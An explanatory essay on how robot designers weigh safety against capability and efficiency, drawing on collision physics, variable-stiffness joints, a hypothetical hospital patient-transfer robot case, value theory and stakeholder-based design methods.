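# Weighing safety against capability in robot design: what can justify the weights

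## What is traded when a robot is made safer or more capable?

Traditional industrial robots mostly work inside cages, but surgical, domestic, care and collaborative factory robots work within reach of people, so their designers have to plan for contact. Low speed, light arms and soft joints make contact less dangerous, but they tend to make the robot slower at its job, weaker or less precise. Engineers call this the safety–performance trade-off. Every finished design gives some weight to preventing injury relative to the work the robot gets done. Physics limits which combinations of safety and performance are possible, but choosing among them is a moral decision, partly because the people who gain from a faster robot are often not the people it might hit.

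### Values, weights and value conflicts

A value is something that counts in favour of one design over another, such as safety or efficiency. In *Design for values*, Ibo van de Poel (2024) distinguishes what people find important from what they have reason to value. Some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but that does not make discrimination valuable. A weight is how much a gain in one value counts against a loss in another.

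Capability is what a robot can do: its speed, strength, reach and range of tasks. Efficiency is useful output for a given input of time, energy or money, so a strong arm that drains its battery in an hour is capable but inefficient. Risk, in engineering, usually means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. Safety is broader than low risk because it means protecting people from any harm the robot causes, including harm whose probability nobody knows. A hospital might have good records of how often a robot arm bumps someone but no idea how often a new software fault would make it drop a patient, and that fault would still count against the robot's safety.

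The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a safe robot functionally, as one that operates within limits that keep the risk to people acceptable. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) remark in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a robot could meet that definition trivially by staying switched off. A switched-off robot does no work, however, and the definition doesn't specify how much risk a robot's work is worth.

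Plenty of designs have drawbacks without involving a value conflict. On van de Poel's account a value conflict exists when three conditions hold:

1. Someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values bear on the choice.
2. Judged by one of those values alone, a different option comes out best than judged by another.
3. No single value trumps all the others.

Without the second condition, the designer could take the option that is best on every count. The third condition concerns whether one value trumps another, meaning that any gain in it, however small, outweighs any gain in the other, however large. Philosophers call this lexical priority. If safety trumped everything, a designer would not need to weigh it against speed, and could rank the options by safety and use speed only to break ties.

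A value conflict in this sense need not be a moral dilemma, where a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. The fact that one arm is safer does not show that the designer ought to build it, because that judgement must take in everything relevant. A value conflict also differs from a disagreement between people. In Van de Poel's example, a lighter car uses less energy, but its lower weight makes it harder to fit airbags and anti-lock brakes. A designer working alone would still face that conflict. People disagree when they hold different views about how important fuel economy is, or whether it matters at all.

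### How a collision ties speed to force

The link between a robot's speed and the harm it can do is easiest to see in a model with two masses and a spring, which Zanella and colleagues work through. Part of a robot, with effective mass m_R, moves at speed v towards part of a person, with effective mass m_H, which is at rest. Effective mass is the share of a body's mass that takes part in the impact. For a robot arm, it changes with the arm's posture and the direction of impact. A spring of stiffness k represents the flesh that compresses between them. As the spring shortens, the robot slows down and the person speeds up until both move at the same speed. At that instant, the spring is shortest and the force is greatest.

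Conservation of momentum gives the common speed, m_R v/(m_R + m_H). Subtracting the kinetic energy at that instant from the kinetic energy at the start leaves ½μv² in the spring, where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is the combined effective mass. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v√(μk)

If a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a person's chest, whose effective mass is 40 kg, then μ is 8 kg. With a contact stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and an arm speed of 0.5 metres per second, which is slower than walking pace, the peak force is about 224 newtons, roughly the weight of 23 kg. The chest compresses by about 9 millimetres. Doubling the speed doubles the force to about 447 newtons.

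Reducing mass or stiffness lowers the force less than reducing speed does, because both sit under the square root. Halving either one cuts the force by only 29 per cent, and a designer who wanted to halve the force by lightening the arm would have to cut μ to a quarter. Slowing the arm is the most effective remedy, but it directly reduces the robot's output. The 2024 review *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* lists the three features that hardware designers usually turn to instead: give in the joints and links, a soft skin that absorbs energy, and light construction. Greater strength conflicts with light construction. ISO approximates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its whole payload, so an arm carrying more also hits harder, although Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which this estimate was often too cautious. Shape also matters,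 because increasing the contact area from one square centimetre to two allows twice the force, and hence twice the speed, at the same pressure on the skin.

The model is rough because it treats flesh as an ideal spring and leaves out the motor, which may keep pushing after the first impact. It also assumes that the person can recoil. If their back is against a wall, they cannot, so m_H is effectively infinite, μ rises to the arm's full 10 kg, and the force in the example rises to 250 newtons.

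### The fastest safe motion

Bicchi and Tonietti (2004), two engineers at the University of Pisa, turned this trade-off into a precise design problem in *Fast and Soft Arm Tactics*. They begin by requiring that an arm working among people never harm them, and put accuracy and speed second. Read literally, this would give safety lexical priority, and the best arm would be one that never moved. They solved a less strict problem, which was to find the shortest time in which an arm with limited motor force can move from rest at one position to rest at another, provided that an index of injury would stay below a set limit if the arm struck someone at any instant along the way. They called the solution the "safe brachistochrone", after the classical problem of the path of quickest descent. They assumed an ideal controller for every design, so that any difference in time came from the mechanism.

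The injury limit is a threshold, meaning a minimum level of a value, here safety, that a design must reach to be acceptable. No amount of speed can justify a design that exceeds the limit, and once a design meets it, further safety counts for nothing against speed. Setting the limit therefore involves all the moral judgement about how to weigh safety against speed.

For the index they used the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which comes from car-crash research and rests on tests with animals and cadavers. In its usual form it is

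HIC = T × ā^2.5

where T is the duration of the impact in seconds, chosen to give the worst case, and ā is the head's average acceleration over that time. The exponent reflects the finding that a head tolerates a violent jolt if it is very short. Bicchi and Tonietti associate a value of 1,000 with extremely severe head injury and treat 100 as suitable for a machine that touches people in normal operation. For a rigid joint they showed that the index grows with speed to the power 2.5, so doubling the speed multiplies it by more than five. Using the data of a lightweight arm in their laboratory, they found that a limit of 100 allowed a speed of about 2 metres per second.

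The last figure, 2 metres per second, follows only if acceleration is in metres per second squared, but the HIC takes it in multiples of gravity, as a publisher's correction to the article confirms. In the proper units, the same limit would permit about 19 metres per second. The comparison of joints still holds, because every joint faced the same limit on the same scale, but the limit does not mark a known level of head injury. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) summarises later crash tests in which researchers found the HIC poorly suited to injuries from robots and proposed contact force as a proxy for the risk of broken bones.

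With a rigid joint, the quickest safe motion is to accelerate the arm at full force to the safe speed, let it coast, and then brake at full force. A stricter injury limit lowers the coasting speed and lengthens the trip. Better software can't recover the lost time because the controller is already ideal, so recovering it requires a different mechanism.

One such mechanism is a spring between the motor and the arm. In the laboratory arm, the motor accounted for 1.2 kg of effective mass and the link, the moving segment, for only 0.1 kg. A person hit by the arm feels the full 1.3 kg if the joint is rigid, but little more than the link's mass if the spring is very soft, because the spring isolates the motor's mass during a short impact. The arm can therefore move faster within the same limit. But a soft spring also makes the arm sluggish, and it tends to swing back and forth around its target.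 Bicchi and Tonietti found that trips took the least time at an intermediate stiffness.

They then compared two ways of recovering speed. The first used a large, slow motor acting through a spring and a small, quick motor fixed directly to the joint. This pair did clearly better than the plain spring when the spring was soft, but hardly better when it was stiff. The second, a joint that could change its stiffness during the movement, did better still, provided that the stiffness could vary by at least half above and below its middle value. The best policy was to keep the joint stiff while the arm moved slowly, at the start and finish, and soft while it moved fast.

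To build such a joint, an engineer can set two motors against each other like the muscles of an elbow, each pulling through a spring. Turning the motors together moves the joint, while turning them against each other tightens the springs and stiffens the joint, provided the springs get stiffer as they stretch. In *Optimal Mechanical/Control Design for Safe and Fast Robotics*, Tonietti, Schiavi and Bicchi built a prototype and let a light link strike an accelerometer at various speeds and stiffnesses. With the injury index limited to 75, the allowable speed fell as the stiffness rose. When they varied the stiffness during the movement as planned, the measured index stayed within the limit.

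So a variable-stiffness joint eases the conflict by letting the robot move faster within the same injury limit. But somebody still has to pick a point on the new joint's curve of speed against injury.

### What later robots did with the idea

Researchers have been designing variable-stiffness joints since at least 2008. That year, *A new variable stiffness design* presented a joint for the shoulder and elbow of a humanlike arm, to address the complaint that robots safe enough to work near people were slow. Part of the joint's advantage was that it could survive hard knocks, which allowed the robot to move faster. The Natural Machine Motion Initiative's *ALTER-EGO*, an open-source mobile robot meant for safe contact with people, has variable-stiffness joints in both arms. Newer designs include one for rehabilitation robots in *DSO-VSA* (2025) and one with opposed motors in *Simulation Modeling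 and Control of an Elastic Shaping Antagonistic Variable Stiffness Actuator* (2026).

Whether soft joints make full-sized robots safer is less clear than the early results suggested. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2010), in *New insights concerning intrinsic joint elasticity for safety*, found that deliberate elasticity in full-scale robots reduced neither the HIC nor the impact force, compared with conventional joints that already give somewhat. Link mass may partly explain the difference. A spring can isolate a person from the motor's mass but not the link's, and the Pisa arm's link weighed very little. For a patient lift, whose links must carry an adult, the later finding is surely the better guide.

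A spring that softens an accidental collision also stores energy, and under a different controller it can make the collision harder. Mansfeld and Haddadin point out that engineers sometimes add elasticity to reach higher peak speeds, and that the faster link is then more likely to injure someone. Lens and von Stryk (2012), in *Investigation of Safety in Human-Robot-Interaction*, treat the stored energy as a hazard in its own right and include it in their safety evaluation of a light, spring-loaded arm.

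The time a joint takes to change stiffness is a further difficulty. *Novel Supernumerary Robotic Limb based on Variable Stiffness Actuators for Hemiplegic Patients* (2022) reports tests of a wearable robotic arm for people with paralysis on one side of the body. The stiff setting always produced the greatest force and the deepest penetration. However, switching from stiff to soft took 450 milliseconds and the collision lasted less than 60, so being soft beforehand protected the wearer better than reacting once contact had begun. The Pisa scheme plans the soft phase in advance, so this delay does not undermine it in principle. But a real joint spends a good part of a short movement changing stiffness, and Bicchi and Tonietti had conceded that a realistic mechanism would probably lower their results for that reason.

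Other engineers have worked on control. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, gave a commercial arm a set of reflexes, such as drawing back or going limp on contact, and got it to switch between them in under a tenth of a millisecond. The arm also finished a task with several stages 3.5 per cent sooner, because it no longer had to stop to change its mode of control. Safety and capability improved together here. A poor design may leave room to improve both, and the trade-off begins only when that room is used up. Škerlj and Haddadin also point out that the mass of the structure governs the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of an impact, and that no feedback controller can lower that first peak. A fast reflex can therefore stop the arm from crushing someone against a wall, but the initial blow still depends on the arm's mass and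 speed.

Variable stiffness also has drawbacks. *AMC26* (2026) notes that joints with opposed motors use a lot of energy to change their stiffness, and that compliant joints are hard to control because they are sensitive to disturbances. A second motor makes the joint more expensive and bulkier. Variable stiffness therefore replaces part of the trade-off between safety and speed with one between safety and efficiency.

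### Technical trade-offs and moral ones

Engineering trade-offs do not always correspond to moral ones. Choosing between stiffness and softness, for example, is not necessarily choosing between performance and safety. *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) shows why, using the example of autonomous vehicles.

Such a vehicle carries many sensors, each in effect a small computer with its own view of the road. One camera may have detected a pedestrian while another has not. Reconciling the two views takes time, so engineers have to trade the accuracy of the car's decisions against their speed. Both affect safety, and which matters more depends on where the car is. If there may be a pedestrian far ahead on an empty country road, it may be safer to take the time to make sure. On a busy street, taking an extra half-second to confirm that someone is jaywalking could be catastrophic. Cooper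 and Levy therefore compare the balance between accuracy and speed to a dial that has to move with the context, and they say explicitly that the tradeoff between speed and accuracy does not map cleanly onto the one between efficiency and safety.

Cooper and Levy's main example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The sensors gave conflicting information, and for more than six seconds the system failed to settle whether a person was in its path. There were no other cars on the road, and Cooper and Levy judge that the car could probably have slowed down safely while it resolved the conflict. Braking would have made the trip somewhat longer but given the system more time to reach an accurate answer. The moral trade-off in that case was between the length of the journey and the pedestrian's life, and it depended on how fast the car was driving,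 not how fast it was deciding.

Stiffness in a robot arm is similarly ambiguous. A soft joint is gentler to a visitor who steps into its path, but a stiff one holds its position better, which matters to a patient being moved from bed to wheelchair. Both considerations are about safety, but for different people. Saying what a technical setting trades therefore requires knowing who is near the robot and what it is doing for them.

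### The transfer-robot case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital system plans to use 1,000 robots to lift patients between beds, chairs and stretchers. The robots will serve 10,000 nurses, who would otherwise do more of the lifting by hand and injure their backs. They will also move among 100,000 bystanders, the patients and visitors whom a robot could hit. The manufacturer can build three versions of the robot that differ in speed. A faster robot does more lifts and so prevents more back injuries, but it also injures more people in collisions.

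| Design | Back injuries to nurses prevented per year | Collision injuries to bystanders caused per year |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 | 2 |
| Medium | 90 | 6 |
| Fast | 120 | 20 |

This is a value conflict by van de Poel's conditions. Safety alone favours Slow, and capability alone favours Fast. If safety trumped capability, having no robots at all would be better than even Slow, because there would be no collisions. The word "capability" can also obscure what is at stake, since the extra speed here protects nurses' health. Engineers don't count a back injury from lifting a patient by hand as part of the robot's safety, because the robot doesn't cause it, but the injury is just as harmful to the nurse.

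Moving from Slow to Medium prevents 30 more back injuries a year and causes 4 more collision injuries. A designer who recommends Medium based on these figures has judged that preventing the 30 is worth causing the 4, while one who stays with Slow has judged that it isn't. Moving from Medium to Fast prevents another 30 back injuries but causes another 14 collision injuries, so a designer who stops at Medium has accepted the first trade and rejected the second. Each choice therefore implies a range for how heavily the designer weighs a collision injury relative to a back injury, which can be calculated from these figures.

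The designers may not have had this weight in mind. They may have picked Medium because its motor was cheaper or because it sounded moderate. The weight describes the effect of their choice on the people involved, whatever their reasons. Declining to choose also implies a weight. If the hospital system leaves all 1,000 robots in their crates, it spares the 2 bystanders a year whom Slow would have hurt, but 60 nurses a year will suffer back injuries that Slow would have prevented.

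## Why do capability, efficiency and safety matter morally?

To justify a weight between safety and capability, a designer needs some idea of why each is worth having. Philosophers distinguish final value, which a thing has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has only for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference with a chain of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs may be good because it gives them pleasure. The chain has to end at something good for its own sake, and everything earlier in it gets its goodness from there.

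We can ask the same questions about a robot's speed. The designer of a hospital robot might say that a faster robot does more lifts in a shift, so nurses do fewer by hand and fewer of them hurt their backs. Hardly anyone would then ask why it is good for a nurse to have a healthy back. Perhaps it is good in itself, or perhaps because pain is bad, but either way the explanation is now about the nurse rather than the robot.

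Being a tool does not prove that a thing has only instrumental value, though. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012; first published in 1983) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between the value a thing has in itself and the value it has through its relations to other things. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article recounts Korsgaard's example of a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which may be good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Korsgaard adds that people value some luxurious instruments for their own sake, but only if they are useful. A finely made robot arm could be valued in this way.

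### From the values to the people they serve

The distinction suggests an argument about what is really at stake when safety conflicts with capability or efficiency:

1. Efficiency is a ratio of useful output to input, so it is worth only what its output is worth.
2. Capability is a power to do things, so it is worth what people use it for.
3. Safety protects life, health and bodily integrity, which is a person's freedom from damage to or interference with their body.
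4. The moral conflict is therefore between the interests of the people whom each value serves.

If the argument works, it is a mistake to treat safety as the moral side of the trade-off and capability as the commercial side. The argument relies on an unstated assumption that a value which gets its worth from something else adds nothing once the designer has counted that thing. The premises are roughly right, but each needs some revision.

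### Efficiency as a ratio

Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011), in *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering*, think efficiency attracts engineers because it looks neutral. An engineer can apparently measure a power station's efficiency without making any moral or political choice. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements with a stopwatch, believed such measurements would even end the conflict between trade unions and managers. But nobody can measure efficiency without first choosing a goal, and the goal may be worthless or evil. Van de Poel and Royakkers give the example of Adolf Eichmann, who was proud of how efficiently he contributed to the murder of six million Jews. His efficiency did not redeem the work and made its results worse.

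The choice of input involves values too, since a machine can be efficient in money and wasteful in energy. The first premise leaves out the value of the input saved. Efficiency rises when the output grows, but also when the input shrinks, which frees the saved input for other uses. A transfer robot that did the same lifts on half the electricity would help no more nurses, but the hospital could spend the money saved on something else. The value of efficiency is therefore the value of the output plus that of the saved input, and the saving may matter a great deal to a poor hospital.

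The transfer-robot case shows why the ratio is not worth pursuing for its own sake. If a designer treats collision injuries as the input and prevented back injuries as the output, Slow is the most efficient design, because it prevents 30 back injuries for each collision injury it causes, compared with 15 for Medium and 6 for Fast. A far slower version whose 1,000 robots together prevented 3 back injuries a year and caused one collision injury every 20 years would prevent 60 back injuries for each collision injury, twice as many as Slow. But it would also leave 57 nurses a year with injuries that Slow would have prevented. The ratio can rise even when almost all the benefit is lost, because it does not measure how many people the robots help or hurt.

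### Capability and the pleasure of building it

Many engineers would reject the second premise. Van de Poel and Royakkers describe an ideal they call technological enthusiasm, the wish to develop new technical possibilities and take up technical challenges. They think it is good that engineers find their work motivating in itself, but enthusiasm can lead engineers to overlook the effects of the technology. A developer of Google Earth, which lets anyone look at a neighbour's garden from above, later admitted that privacy and security were important questions, but that the team had been too absorbed in the challenge of building the program to consider them.

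The extreme case is Wernher von Braun, who designed the V2 rocket for Nazi Germany and later the rocket that took Americans to the moon. He said he joined the Nazi party because refusing would have meant abandoning his life's work. Concentration-camp prisoners helped build the V2, and van de Poel and Royakkers cite an estimate that about 10,000 people died in its development and production, more than its bombardments killed.

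Von Braun's example shows that a love of capability can lead someone badly astray, but it doesn't show that technical achievement has no final value. William Frankena included "power and experiences of achievement" in a long list of things good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. If he was right, building a superb robot arm may be good in itself, as part of the engineer's life, and the second premise is false as it stands. This weakens the argument only slightly, because the engineer's achievement is one more human interest to be weighed alongside the others. The team behind Fast might enjoy their work more than the team behind Medium, but Fast injures 14 more bystanders a year, and it is hard to imagine anyone defending those injuries to a patient because the robot was more satisfying to build.

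Enthusiasm may influence decisions more than it justifies them. Anke van Gorp followed four engineering projects, including an ultralight car and a lightweight trailer that both departed from established designs. According to 4TU.Ethics' *Ethical issues in engineering design*, the teams on those two projects settled trade-offs involving safety by internal norms drawn from their own experience and education. A team that prizes technical achievement could easily bring that preference into its norms without arguing for it.

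The second premise is also too narrow because it ties the value of capability to actual use. A patient lift's reserve strength is worth having even if no exceptionally heavy patient ever needs it, much as a fire hose is worth having in a building that never burns. The value of a capability depends on what people might need it for, and by the same reasoning, the ways people might misuse it count against it. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, asks how far a designer's responsibility for misuse extends, and points out that people climb on bridges, dive from them and throw things at the traffic below. The designer can often prevent such accidents more easily than anyone who comes later, but cannot foresee every use.

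Some capabilities are themselves safety features. A robot that can brake hard is more capable than one that can't, and the point of the extra braking power may be to avoid hitting someone. Whether it has that effect depends on how people use it. Hansson cites evidence that drivers of cars with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. If we ignore reaction time, a machine moving at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a, so doubling the deceleration halves the distance. If the operator then uses the better brakes to run the machine about 41 per cent faster, the stopping distance returns to what it was. Anyone the robot still hits receives about 41 per cent more force, since force is proportional to speed in the simple collision model. A designer could not tell from a "safety" label in the specification whether operators will use the brakes to stop sooner or to go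 faster.

### Safety from fear

The third premise is that safety protects life, health and bodily integrity. Because the argument is about people's interests, it requires only that health is good for the person who has it, not that good health always makes the world better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out, one can hold that health is good for a villain without thinking it good that the villain is healthy.

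People also want safety so that they don't have to be afraid, and Frankena's list includes security as well as health. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Safety and Risk*, distinguishes objective risk, where bad things can happen, from subjective risk, where someone thinks that they can. The two often differ in a hospital. A confused patient may be terrified of a robot arm that could barely bruise her, while a nurse may work calmly beside one with a failing brake.

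Fear is unpleasant whether or not it is well founded, so a robot that frightens people does them some harm even if it never touches them. That gives a designer a reason to make its movements smooth and predictable. But it is better to count fear as a separate burden on bystanders than to include it in an injury figure, because reducing fear doesn't always reduce injuries. A friendly-looking shell might calm visitors and bring them closer to an arm that is just as dangerous as before, so more of them would be hurt. And if a fear is unfounded, a nurse may be able to remove it by explaining the machine, which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing 1,000 robots.

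### Safety from what nobody foresaw

The more serious problem with the third premise is that it is hard to tell whether a design protects people. A low calculated risk isn't enough to show that it does, because safety also covers harm whose probability nobody knows. Hansson bases his argument for this broader view of safety on a distinction from decision theory. A choice is made "under risk" when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "under uncertainty" when they are unknown or only roughly known. Strictly speaking, almost every engineering decision is made under uncertainty. Even when a component's past failure rate is well documented, someone still has to judge whether that rate will hold in a new machine.

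To support this view, Hansson points to what engineers already do. With a safety factor of 2, for example, they design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load it should meet. The factor guards against heavier loads and weaker materials than expected, which engineers can partly describe with probabilities. It also guards against unknown types of failure, errors in the theory and design mistakes. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could allow for its own errors.

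Hansson's best example is an imaginary shipbuilder who produces convincing plans for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis gives an extremely low probability that it will sink. On those figures, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save, and the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong, and the result would then be a disaster. The Titanic's hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People believed the ship could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

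The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an example of how a tiny probability can mislead. Three safety valves in a factory each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But one fire could destroy all three. If there is even a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a fire when the valves are needed, the true chance that all three fail is about ten thousand times greater than one in a billion.

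Someone who prefers probabilities could reply that the analyst should have included the fire, or given some probability to an error in the calculation. That would help with the valves, where the omission is easy to name. It would help less with a failure that nobody has thought of, since any probability given to it would be largely a guess. Before car makers introduced air bags on a large scale around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including some that represented infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers reduced these injuries only by studying real accidents.

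Two robot designs with the same estimated number of injuries need not be equally safe. Suppose that two versions of Medium are each estimated to cause 6 collision injuries a year. One limits its force with a light arm and a weak motor, while the other has a heavy arm and relies on a camera and software to stop in time. Engineers call the light arm inherently safe with respect to crushing blows because it can't deliver one, whereas the heavy arm is safe only while the software works in every situation it meets. Hansson's account gives the designer a reason to choose the light arm.

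It is unclear how strong that reason is. The possibility of an unknown danger could justify adding one more barrier to any machine, however many it already has, so engineers need some other basis for deciding when to stop. Hansson doesn't want to abandon calculation. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson treat safety factors and probabilistic assessment as complementary, with the latter particularly useful for setting priorities and judging what a safety measure achieves. The benefits are uncertain too. The 90 back injuries that Medium prevents are an estimate, and the true figure will be lower if nurses find the robot awkward and keep lifting by hand.

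### Whose interests conflict

With these repairs, the argument's conclusion largely holds. Nurses have an interest in avoiding back injuries. Bystanders have an interest in not being hurt or frightened, including by faults nobody predicted. Whoever benefits from the hospital's savings has an interest in efficiency, and the engineers have a minor interest in the quality of their work. The main exception is that some philosophers think wild places and species have value in their own right, and a robot that wasted energy could damage those without harming anyone's interests. This is unlikely to be decisive for a hospital lift.

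A robot's capability can protect a nurse's back just as its safety can protect a visitor's ribs, so both matter for health. Supporters of Slow therefore can't justify their position simply by saying that safety is a moral value and capability is not. They need a reason why an injury to a visitor should count for more than an injury to a nurse. There may be good reasons, for instance that the robot causes the visitor's injury but only fails to prevent the nurse's, or that the visitor gains nothing from the robot. But these reasons depend on who is harmed and how, not on whether the harm is classed under safety or capability.

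### Counting the same back twice

A designer who sees that capability can protect health can easily count the same benefit twice. A team comparing the three robots might score each one on capability and safety. Under capability, they enter the back injuries each robot prevents, since its speed is meant to prevent them. Under safety, they enter everything that affects injuries in the hospital, which includes the same back injuries.

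The mistake can change the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the team counts one collision injury as three back injuries and measures everything in back injuries.

| Design | Benefit counted once, minus harm | Benefit counted twice, minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60 − 6 = 54 | 120 − 6 = 114 |
| Medium | 90 − 18 = 72 | 180 − 18 = 162 |
| Fast | 120 − 60 = 60 | 240 − 60 = 180 |

The benefits favour Medium if each avoided back injury is counted once and Fast if it is counted twice, although the robots and the number of injuries avoided are the same in both cases. The team said that a collision injury mattered three times as much as a back injury, but counting each back injury twice in effect reduces that to one and a half times.

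The idea of derived value shows how to avoid counting a benefit twice. If speed is good because it prevents back injuries among nurses, the designer should count the injuries prevented and give speed no further credit for them. Speed may have other benefits, such as shorter waits for patients, and these should be entered separately. A back injury can likewise have several separate effects, including the nurse's pain and the hospital's bill for a replacement. The designer should check whether two entries refer to different effects on people or to the same effect under two names. An engineer who thinks speed has final value could enter it separately without counting twice, but would then have to say how much that value is worth relative to injuries.

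### The injuries a slow robot leaves

The opposite mistake is to ignore the nurses' back injuries. Under Slow, 60 nurses a year suffer back injuries that Fast would have prevented, and Medium would have prevented 30 of them. A safety review that counted only the injuries the robot causes would miss these, and might rate Slow nearly harmless because it causes only 2 collision injuries a year. Forgone capability matters morally because people suffer harm when a machine can't do something it could have been built to do.

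Harm of this kind can be enormous. Van de Poel and Royakkers describe how Johan van Veen, a Dutch civil engineer, warned for years that his country's sea dykes were too low. Officials kept the problem from the public, and in 1953 a storm flood killed 1,835 people. It would be odd to call leaving the dykes alone harmless just because the flood was the direct cause of the deaths.

The designer of Slow may share responsibility for the nurses' injuries. Van de Poel and Royakkers list four conditions that usually have to hold before someone deserves blame: the person did something wrong, contributed causally to the outcome, could have foreseen it and acted freely. A failure to act can be a causal contribution, they allow, as when the managers of the space shuttle Challenger failed to stop its fatal launch in 1986. The designer of Slow has the injury estimates and, if nobody forces the decision,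 is free to choose another robot. Whether choosing Slow was wrong depends on the weights. Van de Poel and Royakkers also describe an active kind of responsibility, which applies before anything has gone wrong and includes bringing about good effects as well as avoiding bad ones. On that view, the designer has to consider the nurses from the start, even if the bystanders turn out to have the stronger claim.

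Slow helps the nurses compared with having no robots, but fails them compared with Fast. Both descriptions are true, so a designer who uses only one leaves out part of the case. Hospital records could make the omission harder to notice. A collision with a robot would probably be recorded in an accident report that identifies the robot, while a back strain from lifting a patient by hand would appear only in the sick-leave figures, if at all.

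## Can stakeholders, professional codes or safety standards supply the weights?

A designer may not want to decide alone how many prevented back injuries would make up for one collision injury. The designer could ask the nurses, patients and visitors who will live with the decision. Engineers also have professional codes, and robot manufacturers have to meet safety standards and product law. To settle the matter, any of these sources would have to provide a weight, or at least narrow the range, and the designer would need a reason to accept it.

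### Asking the people affected

Value-sensitive design is a method of identifying the values of the people a technology affects and building those values into the technology from the start. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and colleagues have been developing it since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) divides the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers should repeat as they learn more.

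In the conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. They distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with the technology, from indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never interact with it but are still affected by it. A nurse operating a transfer robot is a direct stakeholder, and a visitor walking down the corridor is an indirect one. In the empirical investigation, designers use interviews, surveys and observation to learn how these people live and what they care about. In the technical investigation, they examine how the features of an existing or planned design support or hinder those values.

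Sometimes a design change makes a hard choice unnecessary. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes an earlier study in which researchers asked caregivers and medical staff about a robot that uses a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming. Caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity. The researchers then developed software that analyses the movement of a person's joints instead of storing the camera footage. This design sacrificed less dignity and less safety, so they did not have to decide how much dignity a prevented fall is worth.

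Zhong and Schmiedel's study concerned a robot that would find nursing home residents, remind them of a therapy appointment and walk with them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were 5 residents, 8 caregivers, 5 therapists, 3 relatives and 2 bystanders. Interviewers first asked what mattered at each stage of the robot's task. They then gave the participant 14 cards, each naming and defining a value, and asked for the three most important at that stage. Two focus groups added more views, and the residents in one watched a real robot at work.

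The study identified 22 values, eight of which did not appear on the cards. Participants most often mentioned competence (the ability to do what people need), followed by individuality, trust and safety. Only caregivers and therapists mentioned efficiency. Some of the most useful findings were small and practical. For example, residents didn't mind the robot overtaking them in the hallway, but they wanted it to pass on the left, adjust its speed and give a signal. A designer who only calculated collision forces would have missed these preferences, and following them in a transfer robot might prevent some injuries while barely slowing the robot.

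The number of times participants mentioned a value should not be treated as its weight, because a value that rarely comes up can still be decisive when it does. Participants brought up autonomy less often than safety, but Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the task itself may explain this. Autonomy became an issue mostly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety mattered for the whole journey.

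Participants also ranked the same values differently in different situations. Every group agreed that a resident could ultimately refuse therapy, even though the staff thought it was good for them. But when residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone afterwards, caregivers worried that some could not judge the danger, and one said, "In this case, safety comes first." Neither judgement gives a general weight for autonomy, because each depends on how much harm is likely and how well the resident understands it.

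The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a framework for home care robots that puts autonomy above every other value, and focus groups of older people and their carers largely supported it, except where safety was at risk. In another study, experts from the care and care-robot industries ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health near the top and autonomy lower. A designer could find support for either order by choosing which group to consult. The published research has a similar limitation. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on values in social robotics and found that all were by researchers working in North America or Western Europe. The review left out physical assistive technologies, so it would not have covered a patient lift.

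### Value dams and flows

Value dams and flows comes closest, among the 14 methods that Friedman and colleagues survey, to a rule for turning stakeholders' opinions into a design. Jessica Miller and colleagues introduced it in 2007, in work on a system for sharing code at Microsoft. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if they are few, and a value flow is one that many welcome. The designers set a cut-off for each, usually low for dams and high for flows. They remove the dams first, then favour the flows among the remaining options.

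This procedure does contain a weight, since strong objections from a few people override the approval of many. That made practical sense for an office system, which can fail if a handful of people refuse to use it. The reason is different for a robot in a corridor, because visitors can't opt out of meeting it and a strong objection may be their only protection.

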